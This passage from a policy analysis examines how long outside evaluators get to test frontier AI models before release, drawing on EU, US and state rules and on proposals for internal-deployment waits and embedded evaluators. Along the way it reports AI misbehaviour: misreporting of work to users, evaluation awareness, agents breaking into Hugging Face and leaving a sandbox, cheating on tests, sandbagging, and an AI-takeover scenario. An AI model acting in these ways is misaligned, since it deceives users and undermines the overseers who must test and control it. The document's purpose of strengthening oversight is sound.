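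Outside evaluators may not have received GPT-6.1 Astra by then. They often get only one or two weeks' notice of a release, and this one was still at least a few days away. If they had not yet started testing, a minimum review period would have made no difference, because the developer stopped the release first.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests had already slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra and, in August, led the company to pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Both cases show that test results can change a release when the developer is willing to act on them. But the outcome depends heavily on the developer's own standard, which outsiders could not check for GPT-6.1 Astra.

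That standard is also hard to infer from the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Its system card, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. The model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Poor reporting to users had been one of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been much better than 6.1 at reporting to users, but OpenAI has published no figures for 6.1 to compare it with.

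### What outside testers found in GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside testing led to a change in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers that detect and block such requests. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused more often under these conditions.

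After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Even without this fix to a second layer of defence, the public would probably have had some protection, because all the variants with full production safeguards had refused the requests from the start.

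SecureBio had access for 22 days before the launch, including 16 working days, compared with four working days for GPT-6 Astra. It found the problem in the first five. The remaining time allowed OpenAI to fix the fault and SecureBio to check the fix. With a four-day window, SecureBio might still have noticed the missing refusals, but it would have had little chance to test the new variant before the launch. Of all these cases, this one best supports a longer window, although it concerns a safeguard against misuse rather than a hidden tendency of the model.

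Some findings depend on tests that nobody could build within a testing window. On 1 December UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI had planted routes for an attacker in its earlier simulations but planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find its own.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

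The public learned about this ability almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. A longer window would have helped only if the test had been ready, and then a few days would have been enough to run it. The result might not have changed OpenAI's decision, because the company had already rated Astra's hacking skills "critical" and the institute tested the models without the cyber safeguards that protect the public versions.

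### What the incidents leave open

These few cases all involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and they are known because a company, a victim or a tester made them public. They don't include dangerous tendencies that nobody has noticed, which are the kind of problem a longer review might find. They also leave out faults that an evaluator reported privately and the developer fixed without announcing it, so they may understate what short reviews already achieve.

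Nobody can know what a longer review would have found. With an extra month, outside evaluators might have run the same benchmark on OpenAI's long-running model and seen it leave its sandbox, or they might have spent the month on biology questions. Even with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's own staff might have noticed the missing refusals before launch without SecureBio's help.

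## Rules and standards that set a review period

Two official texts give a number of days for testing before release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of how long evaluators usually need. The American executive order of 2 June 2026 mentions up to 30 days, which is the longest the government may have a model before other partners get it. Neither text sets a minimum review period, because a developer can release a model sooner without automatically violating either one.

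### Whether the European code requires 20 business days

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These developers must assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025.

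Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer will give the teams that evaluate its model. This includes time to design or adapt tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results, as appropriate for the risk, the evaluation method and how new the method is. As an example, the Code states that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

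A developer that signs the Code therefore commits to giving evaluators appropriate time, which is normally 20 days. A developer that allows only ten should be ready to explain why its case is unusual, but the shorter period does not by itself break the Code.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, so at least 20 business days are necessary in most cases, and anything shorter is an exception. But the same definition allows for innovative methods, and a recital calls for recognition of alternatives that are at least as safe and more efficient. A developer with fast automated tests could cite both to justify a shorter review.

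Elsewhere in the chapter, the drafters wrote firm time limits:

| What the Code times | Length | Limit or example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the developer's safety framework | At least two weeks before release | Limit |
| Giving the AI Office the full report on a model | By release, or up to 15 business days later on certain conditions | Limit |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Five days after the developer learns of the model's involvement | Limit, with exceptions |
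| Delaying publication of outsiders' findings on a released model | At most 30 business days | Limit, with exceptions |
| Keeping a public call for outside evaluators open | 20 business days | Example |
| Evaluating the model | At least 20 business days | Example |

The Code is more naturally read as requiring enough time for evaluation, with 20 business days as a guide. It gives that figure as an example, unlike the two weeks for the safety framework. Its glossary also defines a list introduced by "including" as a minimum, but has no such rule for "for example".

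The compilation by miclchen quotes the sentence without its first two words, which makes the number look like a general finding about how long testing takes. Appendix 3.4 gives no calculation or evidence for the number.

### What counts towards the 20 days

The Code does not say when the period starts. The period covers designing and debugging tests as well as running them. Evaluators can do some of that work before they receive the model, as UK AISI did when it built its simulated coding agent. If an evaluator spent 12 days preparing and eight days with the model, the developer could argue that the 20-day total matched the example. The period is therefore closer to active evaluation time than to the testing window, although it also includes preparation.

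The end of the review period is clearer, because the evaluations are part of the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before it puts the model on the EU market. The Code does not reserve any time after the evaluation for fixing what the evaluators found. If the developer adds safeguards because it has judged the risk unacceptable, it must assess the model again before going ahead, which could take longer than the original tests.

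The evaluations cover a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. Samwald and colleagues list tendencies that could create systemic risk, including misalignment with human intent, disregard for legal duties and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. Evaluators must also use methods that minimise the risk of the model deceiving them, which it could do, for example, by deliberately doing badly on a test.

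The Code ties the appropriate period to the novelty of the method, so a new kind of propensity test could need more than 20 business days. Twenty business days might also have been too few for the further experiments that Apollo Research thought necessary on Claude Opus 4.6.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should get, in addition to time, adequate computing power for parallel runs and reruns, engineering support and, where appropriate, the model's chain of thought, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer could therefore fall short by making several evaluators share one capped connection, as testers described to Axios, even if the connection stayed open for a month.

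### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 of the Code applies to a developer's own testers, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to outsiders. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test the model and to giving them adequate time. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this as something signatories "must" do, whereas NPR reported that European law only recommends outside evaluation. Both descriptions can be right, because the Code is voluntary but commits those who sign it.

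There are two exceptions. A developer may skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, and the developer must know it well. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise;
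- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

A model that is much more capable than its predecessors would not meet the second condition. The exception is more useful for small upgrades, where it depends heavily on what the developer already knows. For example, OpenAI could have overlooked the missing refusals that SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, concluded that the biological risk was no higher than before, and skipped outside review.

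The other exception applies when a developer fails to find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. It can still sell the model, but it must treat the lack of outside review as a source of uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that gave evaluators the 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten of Palisade Research described to NPR would find it hard to justify using this exception.

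The Code's criteria for a qualified evaluator are expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluation, information security and a promise of confidentiality. The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has been working with experts on more detailed requirements. Strict requirements would keep out weak evaluators but could also make the second exception easier to use, because fewer organisations would qualify.

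### The report due at release

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each new model. The report covers the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, the evaluation results, and the access and other resources that internal and outside evaluators received. It also includes any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If no outside evaluators were involved, the developer has to justify using one of the two exceptions.

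The AI Office could use this information to check how many days the evaluators had. But the report is not due until the model goes on the market, so the office may first see it on launch day. The Code does not require developers to delay release while officials read the report.

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days after it was due, provided that it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead and any major changes in the risks, but it need not describe evaluators' access or include their reports. The AI Office might therefore not learn until three weeks after the model's release that an outside evaluator had access to it for only three days.

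The public may never learn the length of the testing window from the report. Signatories publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it needs to include only a high-level description of the results and safeguards. This helps explain why many testing windows remain unknown even though most large developers have signed the Code.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

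The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant to testing time. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed.

Developers that have not signed the Code must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU, but they can show compliance in other ways. They have not committed to outside evaluation under Appendix 3.5. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

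Enforcement of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists the maximum fine for a developer of these models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

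Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92*, lets the office evaluate a model itself when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office's request must set a deadline for the developer to provide access, but the article does not give the office's testers a minimum number of days.

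The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules on access. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission may demand the same access as the developer's own staff, including access to the model's weights, and may set minimum speeds and volumes for the connection. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers were doing. These terms are much stronger than private evaluators usually get, but they apply only to evaluations by the Commission or experts it appoints.

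It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a release. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can, but Article 92 does not specify the timing. The implementing regulation partly supports her reading, because it allows urgent interim measures that include keeping a model off the market. To use these measures, the Commission would need preliminary evidence that the developer had broken the Act, and there would have to be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

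If a signatory gave outside evaluators five days with a powerful new model before releasing it, the Code itself would carry no penalty. The AI Office could ask the developer to justify the short period and, if the answer were inadequate, evaluate the model and require changes. The Commission could fine the developer only if it established a breach of the Act, and giving less time than the example in a voluntary code would be weak evidence on its own. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators had asked for more time to investigate a specific danger.

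A fine would also come long after the launch. Before imposing one, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. This minimum protects the developer's right to respond and does not guarantee evaluators any time with the model.

The Commission started to use its powers in August, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Some questions concerned independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

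On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents and the changes they had made in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

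Uuk also describes an open letter in which several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. A developer's declaration of how long outside testing lasted would be one of the easier ones to check, because the evaluators could confirm it. The Code lets evaluators send details of their access directly to the AI Office.

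### AEF-1, the evaluators' standard

Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1 (2025), with the same number. miclchen quotes it as stating that "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to carry out the stages of an evaluation of a substantially novel system.

AEF-1 goes further than the Code by calling the period necessary rather than appropriate. But its statement is weaker in using "often" where the Code has "most", and in covering only substantially novel systems. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be easy to reconcile with AEF-1's statement, since METR considered that model an incremental improvement on GPT-5.

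The sentence describes how long the work takes, but does not require a developer to wait that long before release. A standard written by evaluators also has no legal force over a developer. An evaluator could cite the sentence when negotiating access or explaining the limits of a shorter assessment.

The two texts agree on 20 days, but this is only modest evidence that the number is right, since one group of drafters may have taken it from the other.

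### The American limit of 30 days

The executive order's voluntary access scheme sets a review period of "up to 30 days", which allows shorter periods. An earlier draft set 90 days, and the industry had asked for 14.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* reports that the president changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause ruling out mandatory licensing. That clause covers only the section that creates the scheme, so it does not remove any powers the government may have under other laws.

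The scheme covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. A model that often deceived its users but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order's wording neither prohibits nor requests a government study of a covered model's tendencies.

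The benchmarking is also classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. Secrecy may be justified for tests that could show attackers which skills matter, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a model should have been covered.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", so they can end before the public launch. After that, a developer could spend weeks working with selected companies or release the model widely soon afterwards. The order sets no deadline for giving the government a finished checkpoint, and a developer could supply an early one.

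A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the scheme, but it may still feel some pressure if it wants the government's goodwill or help in choosing partners for early access. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. If companies follow this advice, the voluntary maximum could become a routine part of their schedules, though they could just as easily offer only a few days.

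Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme. They finalised it in August, but it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. Without a published text, outside evaluators and the public could not tell what a participating developer had agreed to, or how the government would decide between one day of access and 30 days.

### State laws on disclosure

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law sets no testing period, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

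New York's RAISE Act is also mainly about disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. That deadline applies only after an incident, so it doesn't give evaluators time with a model before its release.

California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI developers' safety practices. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some lawsuits. The organisations would have proposed their own auditing methods. They could have insisted on 20 business days with each model, but the bill did not require this.

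Disclosure laws could still affect testing time indirectly. A company that had to publish the length of its reviews might allow longer ones to avoid looking less careful than its rivals. SB 53 provides only a weak incentive to do this, because a developer can describe the involvement of outside evaluators without saying how many days they had.

### Three recorded windows against 20 business days

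Comparing the European number with real cases makes it easier to judge. The following counts include the first day of access, exclude the day of release and are not adjusted for public holidays.

| Model and outside evaluator | Business days | Difference from 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, METR | 20 from first access to release | None |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio | 16 from first access to release | 4 short |
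| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | 3 | 17 short |

If the review period ends at METR's preliminary results, GPT-5's was three days short of the Code's period. This may be the better way to count, because the Code's period is for designing, running and analysing tests. However, METR could have done some of its preparation before it received the model.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI would have had to give SecureBio access on 20 October instead of 26 October, or move the launch from 17 November to 23 November. Six days is a small delay compared with the 15 weeks Anthropic held back its first Mythos-class model. SecureBio had prepared many of its biology tests in advance, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that 16 days with the model were enough for that work. Astra is the only one of the three models released after the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

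UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is much harder to reconcile with the example of 20 business days, even allowing for the scenarios the institute had built for earlier models. To have 20 business days before the launch on 5 February 2026, it would have needed the model by 8 January. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint on 24 January.

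## Earlier deadlines and standing access as alternatives to a pre-release window

The incidents of 2026 partly support a minimum review period before public release, but they also give some reason to think it would come too late. SecureBio had 22 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which left OpenAI time to fix a fault before the launch. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, where a rule about release would not have applied. Several recent proposals would therefore start the review period when a company begins using a model internally. Others would give evaluators continuing access, so that they rely less on any single testing period.

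### The case for a fixed period before release

A minimum period would give developers less control over when outside testing starts and when the model launches. It would also apply equally to competitors, so a company that wanted to allow four weeks would not be at a disadvantage to a rival that allowed four days.

Outsiders can easily check a fixed period because they need only two dates, but they would need a good deal of information and judgement to decide whether an assessment was thorough.

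Extra days also help with steps that more staff and computing power cannot speed up much, such as building a new scenario in response to earlier results. They leave time for repairs too, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A legal minimum would protect that time even when a company was in a hurry.

The case for a pre-release window is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot take them back. A company that finds a fault in a closed model after release can still restrict or withdraw it. A legislature setting the length of the window could start with the 20 business days in the EU's code, although no experiment shows that 20 is better than 15 or 30.

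### Cost, changing models and scarce evaluators

A developer that delays a release loses sales and perhaps its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay to his company's next training run "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His reason was that the top American labs are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. On those figures, a four-week review would use up about 8% to 15% of the American lead.

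But a review before release should slow a company down less than a delay to training would. The company can keep developing its next model during the review, so each model reaches the public four weeks later, but the delays don't add up. A rule that covered every developer selling in a market would also delay Chinese models there by the same four weeks.

Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's delay. The company had gone public earlier in November, and its shares rose about 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The rise is weak evidence, because index funds had to buy the stock that day, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* on the personal blog Tech Trenches.

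Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, fears Amodei's wider plans for AI law would let the largest labs, which have many lawyers, write the rules and shut others out. He also asked who would watch the officials in charge. These objections are stronger against a licence or a veto than against a waiting period, which takes few lawyers to comply with and leaves officials little discretion. Still, a four-week delay would hurt a start-up with a frontier model and little cash much more than it would hurt Google.

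A rule would also have to specify what happens when a model changes during a long review. If every change restarted the review period, developers would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. For example, SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on 6 November 2026. A new period of 20 business days from that date would have delayed the launch from 17 November to 4 December because the developer had fixed a problem. But if changes never restarted the period, a developer could hand over an unfinished model and make large changes later. A reasonable compromise would be to let the original period continue but require a few extra days to repeat the tests that a change might affect, though someone would still have to decide which tests those are.

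The shortage of evaluators is harder to answer. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If the releases were evenly spaced, giving each model a four-week review would have meant up to three reviews running at once, and evaluators would also have had other companies' models to test. If nobody is available to test a model, a minimum period only delays its release.

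A rule could exempt minor upgrades, as the EU's code does for models similar to one already assessed. A small team may also cope better with four weeks than with one, because it can spread the same hours of work over more days. Neither an exemption nor a longer window would create more qualified evaluators, so the rule would probably have to come with funding to train and pay them.

### The AI Futures argument

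*Beware delaying public deployment* raises a more basic objection: a delay that applies only to the public may increase the danger. The essay comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo and known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Its author is mainly worried about two outcomes. In one, a misaligned AI seizes control, and in the other, a small group of people does so with an AI that serves only them. The argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* has these steps:

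1. A company deploys a model internally. Staff can use it and it can do AI research by itself, but the public has no access.
2. The company uses this model to develop a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor to the public. If the successor can and wants to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research and the cycle starts again.
4. The catastrophe would come after a public release, but the goals of the model that caused it would depend on the earlier model that did the research. Once a misaligned model fully automates AI research, it is already in a very strong position.
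5. A safety check before the public release would then probably fail. The successor might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape. Competitors and the model's great usefulness would also put pressure on the company to release it.
6. Meanwhile, the delay would widen the gap between the models that staff use and those the public knows. Society would have less time to understand and react to new abilities, fewer people would have access to them, and outside safety researchers would have to work with weaker models.

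The author therefore tentatively recommends that companies and governments not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The author thinks giving a few trusted partners early access would not help much, because most of the benefits come from full release.

*AI 2027* illustrates the argument with a scenario in which a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the heads of the leading company and the government defer to Agent-5. Only the company and a few senior officials have seen this happen, because public models are months behind.

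The gap between internal and public models already exists. Jacob Brinton's forum post *If it's not safe for the public* estimates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. The estimate comes from a chart of that index in METR's study of the company.

A minimum review period would not always widen this gap between staff and public access. Suppose a company gives its staff each new model six weeks before launch. A four-week review could fit within those six weeks without delaying the launch. If the review postponed the launch by four weeks, staff would have the model ten weeks before the public. The argument is therefore more convincing against delays of several months, like the one for Claude Mythos, than against a review of 20 business days.

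It also depends on how much of the research a model can do. According to Global News, Amodei said that AI could not yet build its own successor without people but might be able to "in the near future". While people still direct the research, a misaligned internal model has less control over its successor, and people have more chances to notice the problem.

### What the author concedes about misuse

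*Beware delaying public deployment* lists several considerations in favor of delay, the main one being that public release makes it easier for people to misuse a model, for example to develop biological weapons or attack computer networks. The author thought the risk of a catastrophe from Mythos-level models was quite low, but expected real trade-offs with later models.

The author thinks delaying the first models that could contribute to a catastrophe probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because gradual release shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. Over the longer term, the author thinks delays are likely, though not certain, to make misuse worse. Biology may be harder to defend than computer networks, but a model that refuses dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology.

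Keeping public models permanently behind internal ones might be best, so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. The author takes this strategy seriously but notes that it would be expensive and need great discipline. If public models suddenly caught up, society would be less prepared than if they had improved in small steps.

The author considers faster AI research "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Competitors can use a released model for their own research or train on its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and reduces the leader's advantage. Developers could try to block such use, as Anthropic has begun to do.

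The essay also acknowledges that internal use may help a company assess a model's alignment, and that delaying public release may be a first step towards delaying internal use. The author was "far from confident" that policies like the EU's AI Act do more harm than good. There is still a good case for a short check of a model's safeguards against misuse before release, since the risk of misuse does increase on launch day.

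### Harm before anyone deploys the model

A deadline set at internal deployment may also come too late. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that a capable misaligned model could do harm while the developer was still training or testing it. A model may already have tools, a network connection and a reason to get around restrictions during training, so a developer needs secure containment and monitoring before any review period begins.

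METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made a similar argument 18 months before the breach. It said that staff could misuse an internal model, the model could act against its developer, and thieves could steal its weights even if nobody was using it. METR wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones earlier, but agreed that testing before release can prevent many harms.

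### Anna Wang's waiting period

Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (November 2026) proposes moving the deadline from public release to internal use. A developer would file a fingerprint of each new checkpoint with an auditor, then wait at least X calendar days before using the checkpoint for anything except safety testing. A legislature would set X, starting at 10 and possibly raising it to 90. Wang expects longer periods to become necessary because some problems, such as those involving many agents, long tasks or a model's memory, take longer to find.

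The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing even one weight changes the code. The developer can therefore register a checkpoint without handing it over, and an auditor with access to the company's systems can later confirm that staff are using the registered version.

Suppose X is 10 days and a developer saves checkpoint A and files its fingerprint on 1 March. The rule covers checkpoint A because it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Until 11 March, staff may test its safety but may not use it to write code, do research or answer email. They may keep training it, because Wang does not count that as internal use.

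By 8 March this training has produced checkpoint B, which has different weights and needs its own fingerprint. Read literally, the rule requires staff to wait until 18 March to use B. But A's wait ends on 11 March, and after that a developer could argue that B is only slightly more capable than A and that staff no longer need to wait to use it.

On 5 March, an agent running on an older model starts attacking outside computers, and checkpoint A could help stop it. The auditor may authorise A by name for that incident only. The legislature or standards body must then confirm or revoke the decision. Staff still can't use A for other work before 11 March.

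Suppose instead that the tests show on 9 March that A deceives its users. Wang's rule sets a minimum wait rather than a safety standard, so it would not stop the developer from using A two days later. If the developer retrained the model and filed the new fingerprint on 12 March, it could not use the repaired version until 22 March. A developer in a hurry might therefore prefer the faulty version. With X at 90, the original checkpoint would be available on 30 May, and waiting another 90 days after every repair would be much harder to accept.

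Wang considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint too but decided against it, because a block would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. New training methods would also pile up during the pause, which could make the next model's improvement more sudden.

Wang has not settled the penalty for a developer that wrongly claims a model is exempt, or how quickly the public body must review an emergency exception. "Substantially more capable" is hard to measure, especially when a model cheats on the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's. "Safety testing" also needs a definition. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills that Wang's rule would probably have allowed.

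In Wang's scenario the developer runs the tests, not the auditor, so her rule would give outside evaluators more time only if another rule or a contract gave them access. Ten calendar days starting on a Monday include eight working days, fewer than half of the EU's 20, and 90 calendar days include about 65. As worded, the rule also leaves public release to other laws.

### Longer waits before a model helps with research

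Wang describes her idea as a version of one that the AI Futures Project briefly discusses in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under that proposal, only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist with AI research. Wang's period is much shorter, initially ten days with a possible maximum of three months.

The nine-month rule blocks fewer uses, however. A model trained on 1 March 2027 could not help with AI research until 1 December, but staff could use it at once for accounting or customer service. Wang's rule would block all of these uses, but for a much shorter time. Her rule does more to protect the company from a model it has barely tested, while the nine-month lag does more to slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next. The lag would probably also give the public several months with a model before its developer could use it for research, since even Mythos-class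 models reached the public after 15 weeks.

Amodei's proposal falls between earlier deadlines and standing access. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the improvement of AI so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November he proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the period. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait after training, with an exception for safety work.

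Critics found Anthropic's 14 days far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days.

Even a legal minimum of 60 days might not slow progress much. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to the proposal. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse.

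These figures are uncertain because they come from a model of events that nobody has observed. They also matter more for slowing AI than for testing it. A 60-day wait would contain about twice as many working days as the EU's code suggests for an evaluation, even if superintelligence arrived only four months later.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) supports Amodei's waiting period but wants the model to be public during that period. Under his proposal, a company could use a model to build its successor only after the model had been public for at least 90 days. Brinton similarly proposed that labs use only publicly released models for their own research. *Beware delaying public deployment* takes much the same view in a footnote, at least for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

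Under Patel's version, delaying public release would not widen the gap in research ability, and thousands of outsiders would help search for faults. But companies would have a strong reason to release models early. Anthropic spent some of the months before June 2026 developing safeguards for its Mythos-class models. Under Patel's rule, each of those months would also have delayed the company's own use of the models for research, so it might have settled for weaker safeguards.

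### Standing access

Companies can also let evaluators follow their work for months, whatever the release schedule. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was an early example. It was a periodic review of four companies, covering February and March, rather than a test of one model.

A periodic review can cover models that a company uses but has not released. It can also be slow. METR published the report on 19 May, seven weeks after the end of the period it covered. The public would have waited more than 15 weeks to learn about a problem that began on 1 February, although METR could have told the company sooner.

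Embedded evaluators should be able to respond faster because they work inside the company. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them with access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that set five conditions:

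- Evaluators should be independent, with full control over what they write and no payment that depends on their findings. The company should not own them or have other significant business with them.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company may remove sensitive material, but only for limited reasons and within a limited time.
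- Companies should not punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or loss of funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with employees.

An evaluator with the right to speak to the board could take a serious concern to people who have the power to stop a launch. It could do this while its tests were still running, instead of waiting for its report to be ready.

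The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as staff of the evaluators METR, SecureBio and Transluce. The evaluators have a professional interest in these conditions, but most of the conditions would also make their work easier for others to trust. The signatories call embedded evaluation a complement to other kinds of outside oversight.

### What companies had put into practice by December 2026

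Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Global News reports that the company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed began in August, before that agreement, so it is a useful precedent but not a test of the new arrangement.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the most detail about Apollo, which will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine four claims:

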